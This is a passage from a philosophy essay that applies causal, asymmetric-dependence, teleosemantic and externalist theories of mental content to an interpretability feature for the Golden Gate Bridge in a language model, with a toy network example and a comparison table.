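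A reader commenting on the dialogue proposes looking at what the network predicts next. If it treats the animal as a horse and predicts that a torch would reveal a horse, it was wrong, but if it gives equal chances to a horse and a cow, the state means "horse or cow". Researchers could sensibly apply this test to the bridge feature by checking whether a report about Lisbon makes the model more likely to write "San Francisco". However, the test leaves open what the prediction itself means. The words "San Francisco" are wrong if they are about where the bridge is, but if they are only a guess at the next words, they are wrong only if the writer continued differently.

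Dretske's solution in 1981 relied on a period of learning, in which a teacher trains the learner until the state responds to dogs and not to foxes or stuffed toys. If a fox causes the state after that, it is an error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Fodor had two objections. First, nobody can say when learning stops, because people go on learning all their lives. Second, if the learner had met the same fox just before the training ended, it would have caused the state then too, so the state may mean "dog or fox".

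The first objection is weak for a language model, because its developers stop training on a particular day and the weights stay fixed afterwards. The second is stronger for a language model than for people, because the training texts include many passages about other suspension bridges, and the feature presumably responded to some of them during training.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's alternative, from 1987 and 1990, was to look at how the causes depend on one another. Foxes can make you think "dog" only because dogs do, and a fox in poor light looks like one. If dogs didn't cause the thought, foxes wouldn't either, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory as three conditions. A symbol "X" means X if:

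1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. If anything else, Y, actually causes "X"s, then its doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s. Without the link from X there would be no link from Y, but the link from X would survive without the link from Y.
3. This dependence holds at a single time, so it isn't a matter of which link came first.

Fodor added the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, but salivating doesn't mean food.

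For the feature to mean the Golden Gate Bridge, the link from Lisbon to the feature must depend on the link from the Golden Gate, and not the reverse. Researchers can edit a network, so this looks like something they could test. Suppose the feature gets its input from two units. One outputs 1 if a passage names the Golden Gate Bridge, and the other outputs 1 if it describes a large red suspension bridge. The weights are 3 and 1:

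feature = max(0, 3 × name + 1 × description)

A passage about the Golden Gate Bridge sets both units to 1, so the feature's activation is 4. A passage about Lisbon's bridge sets only the second unit to 1, so the activation is 1. We can break the link from Lisbon by changing the second weight to 0, and the Golden Gate passage still gives 3. To break the link from the Golden Gate, we have to change the weights so that they add up to 0 or less. Lisbon still activates the feature after some of these changes but not after others.

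It seems natural to choose the change with the smallest sum of squared changes to the two weights. But we can also rescale the first unit to output 10 instead of 1, and reduce its weight from 3 to 0.3, without changing how the feature responds to any passage.

| | Weights | Golden Gate passage | Lisbon passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original network** | 3 and 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lisbon link broken | 3 and 0 | 3 | 0 |
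| Golden Gate link broken | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rescaled network** | 0.3 and 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Lisbon link broken | 0.3 and 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Golden Gate link broken | −0.096 and 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |

In the original network, breaking the Golden Gate link also breaks the Lisbon link, so the dependence is asymmetric and the feature means the Golden Gate Bridge. In the rescaled network, the Lisbon link survives, so the second condition fails. Fodor could fairly reply that his theory concerns laws, not the size of changes to weights, but researchers would then need another way to decide which edit shows what would have happened without the Golden Gate link.

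Researchers can test some related counterfactuals more easily. They can change the bridge's name in a passage but keep its description, or the reverse, to find out which one the feature responds to. They could also train a new model on texts that never mention the Golden Gate Bridge and look for a similar feature. But this would show how the links arose, which the third condition makes irrelevant. And no edit to the model would reveal what people would have written if the bridge hadn't been there.

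### Objections to Fodor's theory

The most serious objection for a language model concerns the steps between a symbol and its cause. The bridge affects the feature only through texts and pictures, so breaking their link to the feature would also break the bridge's link. But if people stopped writing about the bridge and photographing it, a text about it would still activate the feature. The bridge's link therefore depends on the texts' link and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the feature seems to mean the texts.

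Fodor discussed the same problem for dogs and the patterns they cast on the retina. You can recognise a dog by its looks, its bark or its smell, so there is no single pattern that the others depend on. He also thought that a simple symbol couldn't mean an open-ended list of patterns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this helps. If the link from dogs to the symbol survives the loss of any one pattern, and the link from each pattern survives the loss of the others, there may be no basic link, and the symbol would then have no meaning under the theory.

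Fodor's reply works better for the bridge feature than we might expect. The texts and pictures that activate the feature come in many languages and styles, and the simplest thing they have in common is that they are about the Golden Gate Bridge. We therefore have to mention the bridge even to describe them as a single kind of cause. This favours the bridge, or at least mentions of it, over a long list of token sequences as the feature's content.

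Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that a microelectrode could make the neurons for "dog" fire, and that this wouldn't depend on dogs. Templeton and colleagues did the equivalent to the bridge feature when they fixed it at ten times its maximum. Its activity then depended on them and not on any bridge, so the second condition was no longer satisfied. Yet it would be odd if their experiment had removed the feature's meaning. A defender could count only causes that reach the feature through the model's normal inputs, but would then have to explain what makes an input normal without appealing to what the model is for.

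Critics also ask why a fox should be able to cause a brain event only because dogs can. The obvious explanation, that the event means "dog" and we mistake the fox for a dog, is circular, because the theory was supposed to use the dependence to explain the meaning. Networks help Fodor here, because in the original version of our small network the dependence comes from two weights, and we could work it out without saying what the feature means.

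Another difficulty is specific to this example, because the Golden Gate Bridge is an individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that laws relate properties, so there may be a law about unicorns even though there are none, but there is no law about an individual such as the supposed planet Vulcan. Fodor's theory would have to treat the bridge's name as standing for a property, or the feature as a combination of simpler ones, such as "suspension bridge" and "San Francisco".

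### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories begin with the biological idea of a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier hearts to be passed on. So its function is to pump, and it keeps this function even when it fails to pump. Likewise, if a state has the function of carrying information about something, it can fail to do so, and that failure is an error.

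In the usual example, some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbits freeze. These rabbits survive more often, so the neurons become more common. When a fox-shaped bush makes the neurons fire, they misrepresent it as a dog, because dogs are the reason the neurons exist.

Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle whether a rabbit's internal state represents dogs or things that look like dogs, since a rabbit that freezes at both survives just as well as one that freezes only at dogs. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that, of the two, only dogs eat rabbits, so only dogs explain why freezing was useful. Nicholas Agar then argued that by this reasoning the content should be something like "predator of a certain kind", of which a dog is only one example.

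Millikan focuses on the mechanisms that use a state. In her view, the state's content is roughly the condition that held in the past when using the state in the normal way led to success. Nicholas Shea applies similar ideas to individual learning. He also requires that the system use the information a state carries to do its task, and that this use explain how the system succeeds.

In a language model, training plays the part of selection. After each passage, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word that came next and adjusts every weight to make that word more likely. The error for one prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the right word. For example, if a passage about the bridge continues with "Francisco" and the feature raises the probability of that word from 0.2 to 0.8, the error falls from 1.61 to 0.22. Training therefore tends to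 keep the weights that produce the feature and connect it to "Francisco".

This suggests a way to deal with the disjunction problem. Suppose that, over the whole of training, the feature lowered the total error on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge by 400. On passages about similar bridges, there are two possibilities:

- It raised the error by 5, because it made the model expect San Francisco. Then training kept the feature because of the Golden Gate Bridge and in spite of the others, so its activity at those other bridges is a mistake.
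- It lowered the error by 5, because it helped the model to expect words like "cables" and "toll". Then the other bridges are part of the reason the feature exists, though a small part, and its content may be wider than the label.

Researchers could estimate these numbers if they had the training texts and copies of the model from different stages of training. They could delete the feature at each stage and measure how much the error changed on each kind of passage. This is a better test than looking at the examples that activate the feature most, because it measures what the feature contributed, not just when it was active.

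Unlike natural selection, training adjusts one network over and over, with no population of competing networks that reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Justin Garson wants to count it as selection whenever some items persist longer than others because of what they do, even without reproduction. On this view, training counts as selection. But unit 31164353 belongs to the autoencoder, which researchers built after Claude 3 Sonnet was finished, so if anything acquired a function in the model's training, it was the direction that the unit picks out.

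Even so, we have only found which passages the feature was selected for, and the training error depends only on the next word. If every text had said the bridge was in Oakland, training would have rewarded "Oakland", wherever the bridge actually was.

### Can text alone be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's states can refer to things in the world. In the 2026 version, they say that such a state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to what it represents, and that a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

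The first condition is fairly easy to satisfy. People saw the bridge and wrote about it, and their texts shaped the model. The connection is indirect, but many of our own connections to things are too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think and talk about it because others have told them of it.

For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière have two arguments. One concerns fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model of text into a useful assistant. A simple case would go like this:

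1. The model gives two answers to the question of when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, 1937 and 1933.
2. A person marks the answer that is true.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give that answer and less likely to give the other.
4. After many such questions, the model has kept and strengthened the states that helped it to give true answers.

When fine-tuning rewards accuracy, the standard of success is truth, which depends on the world. A state selected by this standard can therefore represent the bridge even if the model still makes mistakes about it. Claude 3 Sonnet had been fine-tuned before Templeton and colleagues studied it, so its bridge feature could be such a state if the fine-tuning rewarded accuracy on the relevant subjects.

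They also argue that the first stage of training, on text alone, can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, which learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves. They limit this argument to domains where the text gives the right kind of signal, and admit that most text is much messier than a board game. It is unclear whether a bridge is enough like an Othello board for the argument to apply.

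They also hold that pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model can learn to match photos with captions by relating the two kinds of data to each other, and the photos don't by themselves give its states the function of tracking the world. If they are right, the feature's response to pictures of the bridge is weaker evidence of reference than it seems.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) finds it odd that fine-tuning should make this difference, because fine-tuning isn't what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content, and a complicated machine might have none. This reply seems right.

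*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a more difficult objection. It accepts the teleosemantic account but argues that the history of selection gives network states different content. In its view, states formed by training on text alone represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning changes them to represent what people believe.

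The two views agree as long as the beliefs of the person in step 2 are true. But suppose she thinks that the bridge opened in 1933, the year construction began. She marks "1933" as the true answer, and training strengthens whatever led the model to it. These states are now wrong if their function is to track the bridge, but right if it is to track what people believe about the bridge.

A comparison with the rabbits supports the objection. A rabbit gains nothing by confusing dogs with bushes, and if it overlooks a dog, it gets eaten regardless of what anyone believes. In our example, the model's reward depends on a person's judgment, and the bridge has no further effect on the reward. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly objects that a language model's history of selection gets its connection to the world from the people who rate the model's answers.

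Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the people's beliefs are mostly true because the bridge caused them, just as our beliefs about uranium come from people who have studied it. This shows that the model has an indirect causal connection to the bridge, which was never in doubt. They could also say that the training had the function of producing true answers, because the developers wanted them. But a theory of original content can't rest on functions that come from people's intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, because those intentions already have content. If the feature's content depended on the developers' intentions, it would be closer to that of the threshold unit, which got its meaning from the locksmith and the nurse.

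The ICML paper therefore seems to have the better argument about models whose rewards come from people's opinions. It is less convincing when rewards come from results, such as whether a program runs or a robot reaches the door, because success then doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The paper adds that a model needn't represent the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, the dispute matters less than the two sides might suppose.

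### More generous forms of externalism

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein go through the leading theories of content, including informational and structural theories, rather than defending just one, and argue that language models do well on each. They see strong evidence that a model's activations refer to objects and have truth conditions. They are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

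The theories all imply that the states represent something, but they can differ on what. On one theory, the bridge feature may represent the bridge, and on another, texts about the bridge, while a third may leave the question open. This is a problem for anyone who wants to label a state, because the right label may depend on which theory they choose.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system. They discuss an imaginary program that rates people's credit and labels some of them "high risk". In their view, whether the label means high risk depends on the program's history and its connections to the world, so examining the program's internal workings is the wrong way to find out. They recommend taking theories that philosophers developed for people and removing the parts that apply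 only to people.

One causal theory of reference is Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone introduces a name for a thing, others learn it from the first speakers, and the name eventually reaches you. Your use of "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to the bridge because of this chain, even if you have false beliefs about it and would mistake the similar bridge in Lisbon for it. A language model learned the name from texts at the end of the same chain. If the model's feature associated with the name inherits the name's reference, then the feature means the bridge, and its weak responses to other bridges are errors.

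This gives the answer most people would expect. But Kripke also required a new speaker to intend to use the name as others do, which rules out cases where she hears the name and gives it to her pet. Cappelen and Dever would presumably treat this intention as a human part of the theory that we can replace. A natural replacement is that training rewarded the model for using the name as other writers do, but then we again have to ask what training selects for.

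### Two networks with the same weights

Philosophers usually call the duplicate that forms by chance in a swamp Swampman, after a 1987 example by Donald Davidson. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version for language models, in which a developer fills a network with random weights that happen to match a fully trained model's exactly. The two networks will answer every question alike, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random one's states represent nothing, because it wasn't selected to do anything and so there is no fact about which of its answers are successes or failures.

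In a second case, a model goes through only the first stage of training but happens to end up with the same weights as one that has also been fine-tuned. Its states can have any content that the first stage gives them, but none that depends on fine-tuning. So on this theory, two networks with identical weights can differ in content, even if they run side by side and process the same text.

Dretske's 1981 theory has a similar consequence, because it fixes content by a period of learning and the random network never had one. Fodor's theory doesn't have this consequence, and neither does a purely informational theory without the learning period. If both networks respond to texts about the bridge, and would respond in the same way if we edited them in the same way, then their states carry the same information and have the same pattern of dependence. On these two theories, identical networks can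 differ in content only if their surroundings differ, as in the hallway and the clinic.

Unlike Swampman, ordinary copies of a trained model have their weights because those weights did well in training, just as a heart has its structure because earlier hearts pumped blood. A defender of teleosemantics can therefore say that the copies inherit the original's functions.

Biology also suggests an answer to Søgaard's case, in which fine-tuning leaves a model's weights unchanged because the model was already so good. Selection can preserve a trait as well as produce it, by removing harmful mutations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Peter Schwartz's proposal that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful. Similarly, we could say that fine-tuning gives a state a function if it would have corrected the weights had they been worse.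 This makes the difference between Søgaard's two models less mysterious, but it extends Schwartz's idea from how a trait keeps a function to how a state gains one.

The verdict on the random network is harder to accept. If someone installed it in place of the trained one, it would soon output that the bridge opened in 1933, and we would naturally call that a mistake. A teleosemanticist can reply that we are the ones who count it as a mistake, because we know what we want from the network. She can also say that the problem is temporary, since even a short period of training would begin to give the network's states functions. Whether these replies are satisfying depends on why we want a theory of content. If we know a network's weights and inputs, its history doesn't help us predict what it will do next. History matters if we want a standard of error for the network that doesn't come from us.

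### Interpreting a network when content is outside it

If any of these externalist theories is correct, researchers who look only at the activations will miss something. Chalmers suggests two responses. The first is to add facts about the environment, as in his version of Lewis's interpreter. For the bridge feature, these would include what was in the training texts, what the raters rewarded and which bridge people were writing about.

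In practice, researchers already rely on facts from outside the network without mentioning them. They know that the model's texts came from Earth and that Earth has one Golden Gate Bridge. But such facts could matter if developers trained a model on many invented documents, because a feature for a company that exists only in those documents might have much the same place in the network as a feature for a real one.

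Chalmers also suggests settling for narrow content. The feature might then mean something like "the famous red suspension bridge that people call 'Golden Gate'". This would be enough to predict what the model writes and how clamping the feature will change it. However, the description uses words such as "red" and "people", and we would have to explain the narrow content of the states for those too. Names also lose more than most words when reduced to narrow content, because their main purpose is to pick out one particular thing.

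The table below compares the causal and historical theories with the two based on relations among states. "Copies" means networks with identical weights.

| Theory | What fixes content | Is error possible? | Do copies share content? | What an experimenter must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | What the state reliably indicates | Not in the strict version, unless we add a learning period or a function | Yes, in the same surroundings, but if we add a learning period or a function, their histories matter too | What activates the state, and how reliably |
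| Asymmetric dependence | The cause on which all its other causes depend | Yes | Yes, in the same surroundings | Which causal links would survive if others broke |
| Teleosemantic | What evolution or training selected the state to do | Yes | Only if their histories match in the relevant ways | The training data, the rewards, and why training kept the state |
| Conceptual-role | The state's role among the system's other states | Only if something else determines which uses are correct | Yes | How the state affects other states and they affect it |
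| State-space | The state's position relative to other states | Only if something else determines where the state should be | Yes | The distances among the states, and which measure of distance to use |
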